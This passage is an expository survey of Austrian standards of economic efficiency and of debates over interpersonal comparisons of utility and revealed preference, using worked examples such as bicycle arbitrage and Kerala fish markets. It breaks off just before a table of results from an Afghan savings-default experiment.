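If nobody can know the optimum in advance, economists cannot measure how far a real market falls short of it. But legislators still have to decide whether shopkeepers need licences and who is liable when a boiler explodes, and many Austrian economists want to be able to advise them that some rules work better than others. Kirzner, Roy Cordato and Jesús Huerta de Soto have each proposed a standard that does not require a known optimum. Kirzner's standard is how well people's plans fit together. Cordato's is whether the law lets people pursue their own ends without interfering with one another, and Huerta de Soto's is how far an institution encourages people to create and discover things.

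### Kirzner on missed trades

Suppose Maria would pay up to $90 for a used bicycle, and Tom, in the next town, would sell his for $40 or more. They do not trade because neither has heard of the other. Many economists would say that society has allocated the bicycle inefficiently. Kirzner (1992), in *The meaning of market process*, rejects this description because only individuals have goals and choose how to reach them. Robbins had described economising as something a person does, and Kirzner thinks later economists were speaking metaphorically when they applied the term to society. He would say instead that Maria and Tom have failed to coordinate. Coordination, in his sense, is the degree to which people's separate plans fit together and exploit the available gains from trade.

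Kirzner admits that at any one moment this amounts to the Pareto criterion, since plans are fully coordinated only when no Pareto improvement remains. He adds an account of how people find the improvements. Suppose Olga, who often travels between the two towns, notices that bicycles are cheaper in Tom's. She buys his for $50 and sells it to Maria for $80. Tom and Maria each gain $10, and Olga makes $30 because she saw something they had missed. Kirzner calls this talent alertness and regards it as the essence of entrepreneurship. Olga's profit attracts imitators, who offer sellers more and charge buyers less, until the price gap barely covers the cost of moving a bicycle.

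"Coordination" can therefore mean a state in which people's plans fit together, or a process by which people discover and correct plans that don't. The difference matters when comparing laws. Suppose one country has five missed trades like Maria and Tom's but bans resale, so nobody corrects them, while another has ten but lets anyone buy and resell. Plans fit better in the first today, but people in the second are better placed to correct their mistakes. Kirzner thinks economists can judge institutions by how well they encourage such corrections.

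He needs the second meaning because the first implies that every economy is always as efficient as it can be, so calling one efficient would not distinguish it from any other. If Maria and Tom would have to spend $60 to find each other and could gain only $50 by trading, they are right not to search. The Chicago economist George Stigler used similar reasoning in 1976 against Harvey Leibenstein, who thought that habit and inertia make firms wasteful. Stigler answered that people stop reducing their ignorance when learning more is no longer worth the resources it takes, so whatever ignorance remains is optimal.

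Kirzner answers that some ignorance has nothing to do with cost. Suppose Tom has pinned an advertisement for a bicycle to a free notice board outside Maria's door, and she misses it because it never occurs to her to look, not because she has decided that looking is too much trouble. Kirzner calls this "genuine error". Since people cannot plan a search for something they don't suspect exists, the error lasts until somebody happens to notice it. Such errors are surely common, but an outsider who sees Maria without a bicycle can seldom tell whether she overlooked the notice or decided that finding a seller was not worth the effort.

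Prices offer a way round this problem. If the same good sells for very different prices in nearby places, and transport is cheap, people are probably missing trades. In 2007 Robert Jensen described a clear case from the coast of Kerala in India, where fishermen used to choose a port without knowing its prices. Some threw away unsold sardines while buyers at a port a few miles away went home with nothing. After mobile phones arrived between 1997 and 2001, fishermen called ahead, price differences between ports fell sharply and the waste stopped. Jensen did not need a list of all the missed trades to show that coordination had improved. But this kind of evidence covers only goods that people already sell. If a licensing law discourages someone from inventing a better bicycle, economists cannot detect the loss by comparing prices.

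Peter Klein (2010), in *Foss and Klein Critique of Kirzner*, suggests that Kirzner is inconsistent about such laws. Kirzner describes the entrepreneur as existing outside any particular set of institutions, yet also claims that some policies inhibit discovery. The two claims are compatible if alertness is a general human ability that people use more when they can profit from it. Olga may be equally observant everywhere, but she has little reason to compare bicycle prices in a country that would confiscate her $30.

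Kirzner warns against extending his argument from markets to the growth of laws and customs. In markets, people correct missed trades because whoever notices one can profit from it. In a barter economy, everyone might gain from using silver as money, but the first person to notice this cannot profit by accepting silver that nobody else will take. Money may still develop as people gradually come to accept goods that are easy to trade again. But Kirzner concludes that the success of markets is no assurance that institutions will improve by themselves.

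### Cordato on plans that do not collide

Cordato's standard applies directly to institutions. In 1980 he started from a single person, who acts efficiently by choosing means that suit their ends, whatever those are. Someone who wants a long walk is not being inefficient by refusing a lift. A society has no ends of its own, so Cordato followed Kirzner's early work and judged it by how well it allows its members to achieve theirs. In a 1992 book he called his standard "catallactic efficiency", after "catallaxy", Hayek's word for the order people create through exchange. Clear property rights are central to it because they make other people's actions predictable enough to plan around, as Vihanto (1999) explains in *Social Contract and Introspection*.

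Suppose a laundry washes sheets in a river, and a dye works upstream empties its vats into the same water. The usual advice is to estimate the harm and tax the dye works accordingly. This advice compares a changing market with a perfectly competitive equilibrium, a comparison Cordato thought irrelevant. On his approach, the problem is that nobody has settled who may use the river for what, so the two businesses have made plans that cannot both succeed. If a court gives the laundry a right to clean water, the dye works can treat its waste or buy the laundry's permission to discharge it. If the dye works gets a right to discharge instead, the laundry can move elsewhere or pay the dye works to stop.

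An economist can apply this standard without knowing which opportunities people are missing. Land registers, the number of lawsuits over disputed titles and the time it takes to enforce a contract are good evidence. But economists often cannot use the standard to choose between two sets of equally clear rights. Either ruling about the river would let both businesses plan. Many Austrians would favour whichever business used the river first, but that is a view about who is entitled to the water.

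John Egger raised this kind of problem in a 1979 comment, "Efficiency Is Not a Substitute for Ethics". As Vihanto reports, Egger pointed out that people do not choose the system of property rights in which they act. Whether the laundry is using its resources well depends on what it owns, so its efficiency cannot show what it ought to own. Cordato's standard is still useful for comparing clear rights with unclear ones. In a city where many families cannot prove they own their homes, an economist can recommend a land register without a complete theory of justice.

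### Huerta de Soto on creativity

In *The theory of dynamic efficiency*, the Spanish economist Huerta de Soto argues that economists now equate efficiency with avoiding waste and have forgotten that it once also meant creating wealth through enterprise. He finds both meanings in a dialogue by the Greek writer Xenophon about managing an estate. An owner can prevent waste by keeping the household in good order, but can also buy neglected land and improve it for sale, or follow the example of merchants who carry wheat to places where the harvest has failed. Huerta de Soto attributes the loss of the second meaning to the influence of nineteenth-century physics. Engineers judged a steam engine by how little energy it wasted, and economists borrowed the mathematics, replacing energy with utility. They came to treat resources and techniques as given, which left only the task of avoiding waste.

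Huerta de Soto calls an institution dynamically efficient if it encourages people to create new opportunities and to coordinate their plans. (Mainstream economists use the same term for innovation or for the best path of saving.) Suppose one country produces 100 units of output a year, the most it can, and never learns to produce more. Another could also produce 100 but wastes a tenth, so it starts at 90, and its potential output grows by 5 percent a year. Even if it keeps wasting a tenth, it will overtake the first country in the fourth year. Huerta de Soto cares more about such growth in potential output than about the waste, some of which he thinks no market can avoid.

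Evidence for this standard could include the number of new firms and products or the growth of output after a reform. These measures do not show what people would have discovered under different rules, although comparing similar places can give some idea. *Israel Kirzner on Dynamic Efficiency and Economic Development* (Espinosa, Wang and Zhu, 2020) applies the idea to poor countries and argues that randomised trials, which offer a programme to some people at random and compare them with the rest, can test only "cosmetic problems". But a trial could help to apply the standard. A government could stop requiring licences for street traders in randomly chosen towns and compare the number of new businesses there with the number in other towns. The comparison would miss discoveries that nobody made in either group, but it would be better evidence than a theoretical argument that licences discourage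 discovery.

Creativity and coordination can also conflict. The first cars upset the plans of buggy makers, an example of what Joseph Schumpeter called "creative destruction". Huerta de Soto replies that Schumpeter overlooked how entrepreneurs also bring plans back into line. Entrepreneurs may do so in the long run, but somebody comparing two laws today may have to decide how much disruption a new product is worth. Garello's *Entrepreneurship and Progress* makes a similar objection to Kirzner, arguing that entrepreneurs can disrupt plans as well as align them, so more coordination does not always bring more progress.

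Huerta de Soto claims that efficiency and justice coincide. People who may keep what they create have a reason to be creative, and he thinks justice gives them a right to keep it. The two often support each other, but they could conflict over patents. Suppose two chemists independently create the same drug a week apart. If people may keep what they create, the second chemist may sell the drug too. But if patents led to many more new drugs, a society that wanted creativity would let the first chemist stop the second from selling it. Efficiency and justice therefore coincide here only if patents don't have this effect, which is a question of fact.

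### Rothbard and Rizzo against efficiency

Other Austrians wanted to give up the concept of efficiency altogether. In his 1979 comment *The Myth of Efficiency*, Rothbard objected that anyone who calls a policy efficient must first decide whose ends it should serve. Since people's ends conflict, he thought adding them up into a measure of social efficiency was meaningless. He denied that even one person's actions could be efficient, because that would require perfect knowledge of the future.

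This last argument sets too strict a standard, because people can make better or worse choices without perfect knowledge. Rothbard added that action is a learning process, but this supports Kirzner's proposal to judge institutions by how well people in them learn.

His question about whose ends matter is harder to answer. Suppose Tom's neighbour Leo was hoping to buy the bicycle for $45, the most he would pay. Olga's purchase spoils his plan. Kirzner can correctly reply that coordination has still improved, because if Leo had bought the bicycle, he and Maria would be missing a trade. But Leo could then have sold it to Maria at a profit, so he is worse off than he would have been without Olga. An economist can report that the final arrangement leaves no missed trade among them, but must weigh Leo's loss against the others' gains to say that it is better for all of them taken together.

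Mario Rizzo (1980) argued in *The Mirage of Efficiency* that finding the most efficient legal rule takes so much information that efficiency is impractical as a standard. According to a summary called *The Economics of Strict Liability*, he used this argument to criticise the law of negligence, under which a manufacturer pays for an accident only if it was careless. After a boiler explodes, for example, a judge may have to estimate what a safer design would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented, while the technology keeps changing. Rizzo preferred strict liability, under which the manufacturer pays if its boiler caused the harm, however careful it was.

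Simpler rules make it easier for people to plan, and Cordato could also give this as a reason for them. But an economist who cannot find the best rule may still recognise a bad one. If a five-dollar valve would prevent most boiler explosions, a judge can see that it is worth fitting without knowing how boiler design will develop.

### Lachmann's doubt

Ludwig Lachmann, a colleague of Kirzner's at New York University, questioned whether markets tend towards coordination. People act on guesses about what others will do, and alertness does not let them foresee the future. Two companies may each build a hotel in a small town because each expects the other to stay away. Both plans then fail, and neither company could have foreseen this from room prices when it started building.

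Mainstream economists face this problem too, because their usual theory of competition assumes that everyone takes prices as given. As Arrow pointed out in 1959, that leaves nobody to change prices when they are wrong. Boettke and D'Amico (2010), in *Corridors, Coordination, and the Entrepreneurial Theory of the Market Process*, credit Kirzner with filling this gap. They cite Franklin Fisher's argument that the theory of markets needs an account of how an economy reaches equilibrium. Without one, they write, the welfare theorems would be little more than "a set of unjustified beliefs".

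Kirzner describes his reply to Lachmann as a middle ground. In his view, people never know everything about one another's plans, but entrepreneurs tend to reduce this ignorance. Tastes and techniques keep changing, he argues, but usually slowly enough for these corrections to have a visible effect. This is an empirical claim, and the evidence is mixed. The sardine markets and Vernon Smith's early experiments support it for goods that people use soon after buying them. In 1988, however, Smith and two colleagues reported on laboratory markets for an asset that participants could hold and resell over many rounds. Prices often rose well above the dividends the asset could be expected to pay, then crashed. Lachmann's doubt is therefore most serious where people buy things because of what they expect others to pay later.

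Such markets also show that a profitable trade need not improve coordination. Suppose a speculator buys a house for $200,000 and sells it for $300,000 to someone who expects to resell it for $400,000. The price then falls to $150,000. The speculator has made a profit by helping someone to act on a mistaken plan. Klein and Briggeman (2008), in *Israel Kirzner on Coordination and Discovery*, argue that profitable activity is usually coordinating but not always, and that Kirzner was wrong to make the stronger claim. (This is Daniel Klein, not Peter.)

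Boettke and D'Amico defend Kirzner by limiting his claim to what they call a "corridor", the existing framework of law, money and moral beliefs. They argue that within this corridor, entrepreneurs bring plans into line with people's tastes and the available resources. This limit is reasonable if economists can say in advance where the corridor ends. Otherwise, a defender can explain any crash by saying that the economy must have left the corridor.

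### Whether more coordination is better

The economist Patrick Gunning accuses Kirzner of concealing a judgement about social welfare. In *Austrian Welfare Economics?*, he asks why anyone should care whether entrepreneurs reduce error. He finds the answer in Kirzner's 1979 book, which praises institutions that lead to "the steady improvement of mankind" but does not define this improvement. Gunning adds that every real policy has losers, so an economist who approves of a policy has to bring in a judgement from outside.

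In 1998 Kirzner restated his standard without the vague phrase. He argued that an economist who knows only how people rank their options and what they start with can judge objectively whether a policy improves coordination. Kirzner regards this judgement as value-free, because someone who prefers discord can accept the finding and obstruct entrepreneurs. Boettke and D'Amico, however, describe the same proposal as a "proxy" for social welfare. A proxy is useful only if it rises and falls with what it stands for, so their defence raises Gunning's question again.

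Taking people's rankings as given also limits what entrepreneurs can discover in Kirzner's theory. Olga finds Maria a better way to get what she already wants, but does not change what Maria wants. Espinosa and colleagues interpret his idea of dynamic efficiency more broadly, to include the discovery of new desires. But if Maria wants a bicycle only because she saw Olga riding one, whether she is better off may depend on whether an economist chooses to judge by her old ranking or her new one.

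Klein and Orsborn, in *Coordination in the History of Economics*, think that economists should be open about the evaluation involved. They distinguish two meanings of coordination. People coordinate with one another when they all drive on the same side of the road. An arrangement can also be well coordinated in the way a room is well furnished, which is partly a matter of taste. Horwitz (2010), in *Kirznerian Entrepreneurship as a Misesian Solution to a Hayekian Problem*, answers that Kirzner meant the coordination that entrepreneurs bring about by bridging gaps in people's knowledge, not this second kind. We can see that Olga brought Maria's and Tom's plans together without making a judgement of taste, but this supports only the factual part of Kirzner's claim.

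In *The Meaning of "Economic Goodness"*, Kirzner (2010) complains that Klein and Briggeman reject every purely economic sense of "good". Economists can define such a sense. If "economically good" just means "coordinated", then it is a fact that Olga's trade was economically good. But suppose a broker introduces a man who wants to sell a kidney to a patient who wants to buy one. Supporters and opponents of kidney sales can agree that the broker has improved coordination and still disagree about whether the law should allow the sale. Kirzner's definition cannot settle their dispute, because the opponents do not think that all plans deserve to succeed. In 1992 he had gone beyond the definition by calling coordination a "desideratum", meaning something worth wanting. That is a value judgement, though most people would share it for ordinary goods such as bicycles and sardines.

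Garello would replace coordination with Hayek's idea of order, and would accept a new rule only if it protected people's legitimate expectations. Most people would say that the law should protect a homeowner's expectation of keeping her house but not a buggy maker's expectation of keeping his customers. To explain why, they need a view about what each person is entitled to. Garello concludes that the search for a welfare economics free of value judgements has failed.

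## Can one person's satisfaction be compared with another's?

When Olga bought Tom's bicycle and sold it to Maria, Leo lost his chance to buy it for $45. Most people would guess that the other three together gained more than Leo lost. Economists call a claim that one person's gain in satisfaction is larger or smaller than another's loss an interpersonal comparison.

The question of whether one person would gain more satisfaction than another is easily confused with the ethical question of whether the larger gain ought to count for more. Suppose Clare has a migraine, Joe has a slightly sore toe, and there is one painkiller. Someone can be sure that Clare would gain more from the painkiller and still think Joe should keep it because he bought it.

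The answer to the question about satisfactions matters more to some positions than to others:

| Position | What it gives up if comparisons can be factual | What it gives up if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Pigou | Nothing | The claim that economists can find that moving income from rich to poor raises total satisfaction |
| Hicks in 1939 | His main reason for considering only Pareto improvements | Nothing |
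| Kaldor | His reason for asking about payments that nobody makes | Any claim that a change with uncompensated losers raises total satisfaction |
| Bergson and Samuelson | The view that weighing people against one another is purely a matter of ethics | Nothing |
| Rothbard | The claim that economists can never show that a government has raised social utility | Nothing |
| Kirzner | Nothing, though critics could ask whether better coordination raises total satisfaction | Nothing |

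David Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, argues that the compensation test only hides the need to compare people's utility, so economists must treat utility as comparable if they want to call abolishing a tariff an improvement. That goes slightly too far, because economists could take the weights for different people's gains and losses from somebody's ethics, as Bergson proposed.

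### Robbins and the Brahmin

In the first edition of his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins attacked arguments like Pigou's for moving income from rich to poor. The reasoning behind them is that people value each extra pound less as their income rises, so a pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Robbins accepted that one person can rank the uses of an extra pound, but denied that we can use such a ranking to compare that person's satisfaction with anyone else's.

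Robbins argued that if you and I disagree about which of two goods a man prefers at certain prices, we can ask him or watch what he buys. We can't settle in the same way whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Each man may insist that his own satisfaction is greater. Neither can look into the other's mind, and Robbins wrote that a blood test "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction".

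Jevons had described the difficulty more precisely in 1871. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes the passage in full. One person's mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another's, but if it felt everything more strongly in the same proportion, that person would still make the same choices. Someone who gets 2 units of pleasure from an apple and 1 from a loaf picks the apple, and so does someone who gets 2,000 and 1,000.

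Robbins illustrated the problem in 1938 with a story he remembered reading. An official in India was explaining utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin, who replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he did not see how anyone could prove him wrong.

Robbins objected in 1932 that nobody could verify whether such comparisons "are true or false". As Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* points out, this differs from calling them "meaningless", the view that Putnam and many others have attributed to him, because a meaningless claim would be neither true nor false. Robbins was also willing to rely on the comparisons. In 1938 he described his politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and wrote that political calculations which do not treat people as equal are, in most cases, "morally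 revolting". He asked only that economists state their assumption openly, by saying that the transfer raises social welfare if people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. In the same comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he called the practical implications of his differences with Harrod "very slender".

Bentham had similarly admitted that you might as well add 20 apples to 20 pears as add one man's happiness to another's (quoted in Binmore 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*). He continued to add people's happiness together because he thought political reasoning would stop without it.

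Robbins was less clear about what kind of assumption this was. In 1932 he wrote that in our hearts we do not believe people are equally capable of satisfaction, which is a belief about facts. In the second edition he wrote instead that we do not regard their satisfactions as "equally valuable", which is a belief about values. Scarantino points out a similar change in Robbins's description of comparisons, from a convention to a judgement of value. But a claim does not become a value judgement because nobody can check it. A guess at how many birds flew over Rome on the day Caesar died is still a factual claim.

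His stronger argument is that even if economists could prove that a policy raised total satisfaction, it would not follow that the government ought to adopt it. Suppose Clare gets twice as much satisfaction as Joe from any given income, so that an income of y gives Joe √y and Clare 2√y. There is an income of 100 to divide between them.

| Division | Clare's satisfaction | Joe's satisfaction | Total |
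|---|---|---|---|
| Clare 80, Joe 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Clare 50, Joe 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Clare 20, Joe 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

Someone who wants the largest total satisfaction gives Clare 80, while someone who wants the two people to be equally satisfied gives her 20, even if both agree on how much satisfaction each person gets from a given amount. Sen used a similar case in 1973, in which the person who gets less satisfaction from money is disabled, to argue against simply adding up satisfaction. So even if the Brahmin were right about his capacity for happiness, he would still need an argument that this entitles him to more.

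### Equality without a unit

Rothbard rejected Robbins's conditional assumption that two people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. He argued that calling the two capacities equal means nothing when there is no unit in which to measure them, even if the assumption is described as an ethical one.

But we can often judge that two things are equal without a unit, as when we see that two lamps are equally bright. *10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) makes the general point that an objective comparison of two people would not imply that utility is measurable. Rothbard's objection is stronger without the word "unit". One person can look at both lamps, but nobody feels both Clare's satisfaction and Joe's, so a defender of comparisons needs some other common standard.

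### Rough judgements of fact

Harrod, replying to Robbins in 1938, admitted that comparisons of satisfaction between people are vague. But he thought economists could seldom do better than conjecture outside a limited field, so it was "possibly rather ridiculous" for them to be so strict about this one subject. In his view, they should make such comparisons cautiously and stay within common sense.

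Little gave a philosophical reason for trusting common sense. We say that one person is happier than another because of how they look, talk and behave, and we mean this as a description. A sceptic who rejects such evidence should also doubt that other people have feelings at all, since we learn that in the same way. This is a good reply to someone who says that we can know nothing about other people's minds, but it does not fully answer Jevons, who could accept that Clare and Joe both feel pain when they wince and still ask whether they feel the same amount. Little also has to assume that similar behaviour goes with feelings of similar strength. Terence Hutchison had to assume this too, because according to Scarantino he claimed in 1938 that scientists could define comparisons in terms of people's observable reactions to a stimulus.

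People behave as if they can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Levy and Peart recall Philip Wicksteed's 1910 account of a mother sharing out milk. On a normal day everyone gets some, including the cat. If the dog has swallowed poison and milk is the remedy, the dog gets most of it and the cat may get none. She has done well if every want she met was at least as important as any she left unmet. But "important" can mean two things here. She may give the youngest child more because he is hungriest, or because she thinks he has the best claim. Wicksteed did not think science could prove such comparisons.

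In 1972 Yew-Kwang Ng proposed calling such comparisons "subjective judgements of fact", meaning estimates of something factual when the evidence is too weak to settle it. A doctor's guess at how long a patient will live is one example. Two doctors may disagree about it without expressing a moral opinion. Ng thought economists were entitled to make such estimates in their own field, and were often better placed than other people to do so.

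Ng's examples in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* are persuasive when the difference is enormous. He asks you to imagine being thrown into a pool of boiling water. Most people will agree, he says, that your wish to avoid this is at least a hundred times stronger than his wish to avoid an ant bite. Here we rely on knowing that human bodies react to burns in much the same way. Knowing this helps much less in deciding whether a concert ticket would please Clare more than Joe.

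### Counting noticeable steps

Ng also proposed a unit of satisfaction, the smallest difference a person can notice. If you like two spoons of sugar in your coffee, you can probably tell 2 spoons from 1.5 but not from 1.9999. You might be unable to tell 2 from 1.95, or 1.95 from 1.9, yet notice the difference between 2 and 1.9. Francis Edgeworth, an Irish economist, suggested in 1881 that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice is the same size for everybody, which he called "a first principle incapable of proof". If so, an observer could compare people's satisfaction by counting these increases.

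Ng tried to derive it from something more basic. His main axiom is that society is better off if at least half its members notice an improvement and the rest notice no loss. Now take changes that are just too small to notice. If half the people gain one such step and the other half lose one, Ng infers that social welfare stays the same. Two of these changes among four people give a striking result:

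| | Ann | Ben | Clare | Joe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Ann has gained two steps and Joe has lost two, but social welfare has not changed. A step must therefore count equally whoever gains or loses it, and social welfare is the sum of everyone's steps.

The derivation is ingenious, but the axiom is about what makes society better off, so it answers the ethical question and leaves open the factual one of whether a step feels as large to Joe as to Ann. Ng's rule also favours people who notice finer differences. If a wine taster notices twenty steps between a poor wine and a good one and Joe notices two, the rule gives the taster's improvement ten times the weight of Joe's. The taster may enjoy the good wine ten times as much, or may only be better at telling wines apart.

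### Imagining oneself in another's place

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that we compare people's satisfaction by imagining ourselves in their position. To judge how much a vegetarian would enjoy a steak, you would have to imagine eating it with the vegetarian's tastes and upbringing rather than your own.

You need some reason to think that what you imagine matches what the vegetarian feels. Harsanyi thought that differences in taste have causes, such as biology and education, and that people react similarly once we allow for these. He also argued, as a principle of scientific method, that if two people behave alike in every observable way, it is unwarranted to assume a hidden difference between them. On this view, no one need believe in the Brahmin's extra capacity unless he can point to some evidence for it.

 

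This principle is the strongest answer to Jevons, though it does not prove him wrong. It gives us a way to choose a hypothesis when the evidence doesn't settle the question, much as astronomers assume that gravity works the same way in galaxies they cannot visit. Equal capacity for satisfaction is therefore a reasonable working assumption about facts, whereas Robbins saw it only as a convention. The principle helps less when people differ visibly. If Joe groans at every knock and Clare never complains, Joe may feel more pain or may just express it more freely.

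Harsanyi had a separate argument for adding satisfactions up. Suppose you had to choose a society knowing that you had an equal chance of becoming any of its members. He argued that a rational person would choose the one with the highest average utility. He inferred utility from how people choose between gambles, and Sen objected that such numbers may not measure satisfaction. Someone may turn down a fair bet because she dislikes risk, even if she would greatly enjoy the winnings.

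Arrow discussed a more modest comparison, which he called "extended sympathy", of the form "it is better to be Clare in this situation than Joe in that one". Such judgements can show who is worse off, but not whose gain is larger. Knowing who is worse off is enough for some of the rules that avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem. But the judgements help only if different judges agree. A scholar may think it better to be a poor scholar than a rich banker, while the banker thinks the opposite, which gives society two more preferences to reconcile. Arrow was also uneasy about extended sympathy because it seemed to deny something about the autonomy of individuals.

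### Comparing some changes but not others

Sen argued in 1970 that economists can make rough comparisons of people's welfare even when they can't make exact ones. His example was the emperor Nero, who supposedly enjoyed watching Rome burn. We can be sure that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained, even if we don't know exactly how to compare his pleasure with their pain.

Sen called this partial comparability. Suppose Clare and Joe each have a scale that measures the strength of their own satisfactions, and the evidence shows only that one of Joe's points is worth between half and two of Clare's. Three policies would help Clare and hurt Joe:

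| Policy | Clare gains (her points) | Joe loses (his points) | Net change in Clare's points | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | +2 to +5 | Rises |
| B | 3 | 2 | −1 to +2 | Unclear |
| C | 1 | 3 | −5 to −0.5 | Falls |

An economist can rank policy A above doing nothing, and doing nothing above policy C, without knowing exactly how many of Clare's points one of Joe's is worth. Better evidence would settle more cases. If it showed that one of Joe's points is worth at most 1.25 of Clare's, the economist could conclude that policy B would also raise the total.

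The method needs a measure of the size of each person's own gains, which ordinal utility doesn't provide, and somebody has to justify the range. It also doesn't settle the ethical question of whether a larger total is better. If Joe is already much worse off than Clare, someone who gives priority to the worst-off can reject policy A while agreeing that it raises the total.

### What people report about their lives

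Researchers usually measure satisfaction by asking people about it. The British government's statisticians, for example, ask people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "completely". Treasury guidance from 2021 values a one-point rise for one person for one year at about £13,000, which treats a point as worth the same whoever reports it.

Answers to questions about life satisfaction are fairly stable. Alan Krueger and David Schkade questioned 229 women twice, two weeks apart, and reported in 2008 that the correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. One person's score on one day is therefore too noisy to be very informative, but averages over large groups are more reliable.

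The answers also predict what people do. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) found, in about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in three countries, that those who gave lower scores were more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods later. The relationship was nearly linear. This would be hard to explain if people chose their numbers arbitrarily. But it does not rule out Jevons's possibility, because someone who felt everything a thousand times more strongly would leave the same job at the same score.

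Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) raised a more practical objection. Survey answers put people in order, but the steps between the answers may not be equal. Suppose two people in one town both answer 6, and two in another answer 3 and 8. The first town has the higher average, at 6 to 5.5. But if true satisfaction rises with the square of the answer, the second town has the higher average, at 36.5 to 36. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and found that they could reverse the standard results by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible. Stretching the scale cannot reverse the ranking if one town's answers are all higher than the other's, but in real surveys the answers of different groups nearly always overlap.

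They also tested the assumption that different groups turn their feelings into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected it. An earlier survey by Gary King and colleagues (2004) shows how such differences can mislead. People in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people with different amounts of influence. Measured against those descriptions, the Chinese respondents had less say than the Mexicans.

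Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to well-being. They asked about 3,350 online workers questions that had the same objective answer for everyone, so that any differences would come from how people used the scale. They found large differences, some of which were correlated with characteristics such as age. Correcting for them changed some of the usual results about well-being but not others. Differences in scale use are therefore a problem that researchers can measure and partly correct.

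### What would settle the factual question

Calibration can show that Clare says "7" where Joe says "5" for the same thing. To show that it feels the same to both of them, researchers would need a measure that does not depend on anyone's choice of words.

Brain scans are the obvious candidate for comparing one person's experience with another's. A researcher could look for brain activity that rises and falls with one person's reported pain, then test whether it also explains why some people report more pain than others. Marie-Eve Hoeppli and colleagues (2022) tried this with 101 people and painful heat. The scans detected responses to small changes in heat within each person, but the researchers found no activity that matched the wide differences in reported pain between people. This method therefore does not yet support comparisons between people.

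A better measure might succeed. To be convincing, it would have to predict reports and behaviour in people outside the sample used to develop it, and fit what biologists know about how nerves and brains produce feelings. Someone could still suppose that the same brain activity feels a thousand times stronger to the Brahmin than to his neighbour, but there would be no evidence for the difference and so, by Harsanyi's principle, no reason to believe in it.

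## Do people's choices show what is good for them?

Economists who judge a policy seldom have brain scans to go by. They usually have records of what people bought, and they treat a purchase as a sign that the buyer is better off. Suppose Joe buys a packet of cigarettes. An economist might conclude three things:

- Joe prefers the cigarettes to anything else he could have done with the money.
- Getting what he prefers makes him better off.
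- Other people should let him buy them.

A doctor could agree that Joe prefers to smoke, deny that smoking is good for him, and still think nobody should stop him.

The Pareto criterion and Rothbard's theory both start from Joe's choice. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off by their own ranking, so an economist applying the criterion needs to know only what Joe prefers. The judgement that Joe is better off becomes a claim about his welfare when the economist adds that Joe is the best judge of it. That assumption is the first of the three postulates that Hands examines in Blaug's work. Rothbard relied on demonstrated preference, so he inferred only that Joe expected to gain when he bought the packet.

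### Preference, satisfaction and welfare

People's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice does not show that he would rather die than live with her. People also choose strategically. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, points out that voters could elect a president unanimously even though many of them would have preferred another candidate.

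Even a genuine preference may not match what is good for the person who has it. Mongin quotes the welfare economist J. de V. Graaff, who in 1957 defined a person's welfare ranking as identical to their preference ranking. Mongin finds this extraordinary, because a smoker can prefer to keep smoking while knowing that he would be better off overall if he stopped, even allowing for how much he would miss cigarettes.

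In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), Pigou defined a person's economic welfare as their satisfactions and warned that these can differ from their desires. People may want something that disappoints them. Even when they make no mistake, they may want one thing much more than another without enjoying it much more. Choosing A over B therefore shows only that someone expects more satisfaction from A.

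Pigou imagined two students with the same temperament who make the same tour of Europe. One stays in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels, and each is used to living that way. He saw no reason to think the rich student has a better time, although both would always rather have more money than less. This is a guess, but it shows how a person could get more of what they prefer without becoming more satisfied.

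In a 2012 book, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that preferences are at most evidence of welfare. In his view, a preference is an overall comparison based on everything a person cares about, including other people and moral principles. Someone who secretly gives a month's pay to famine relief prefers to do so, but not because it is good for her. So her welfare can't simply be getting what she prefers. But when people choose for their own benefit, understand the options and judge them well, their preferences are a good guide to what is good for them. A shopper's choice of a familiar jam is therefore much better evidence of welfare than a 25-year-old's choice of pension.

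There can also be reasons to respect people's choices other than their welfare. According to *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (Green, 2019), Mill distinguished people's interests from their preferences and thought people should be free to do as they please unless they damage other people's interests. On this principle, Joe may smoke alone even if it harms him, and Dan's dislike of his neighbour's new car gives him no grounds to block the sale. Green proves that, under certain assumptions, a change satisfies Mill's principle exactly when it satisfies the Pareto criterion. One assumption is that people prefer whatever serves their own interests when nobody else's are affected, which is not true of Joe if smoking harms him.

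### A savings account in Afghanistan

It is also harder to infer what is good for people from their choices if those choices depend on something that seems irrelevant. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tested this with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone company, who each received a savings account linked to their salary. By default, the company paid 5 percent of salary into the accounts of a randomly chosen half of the employees and nothing into the rest. Any employee could choose a rate from 0 to 10 percent by calling, visiting or texting the personnel department.

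The company also offered some employees, again at random, a bonus on what they saved. They lost it if they withdrew any money in the first six months. After two paydays, the shares of employees who were contributing were as follows:

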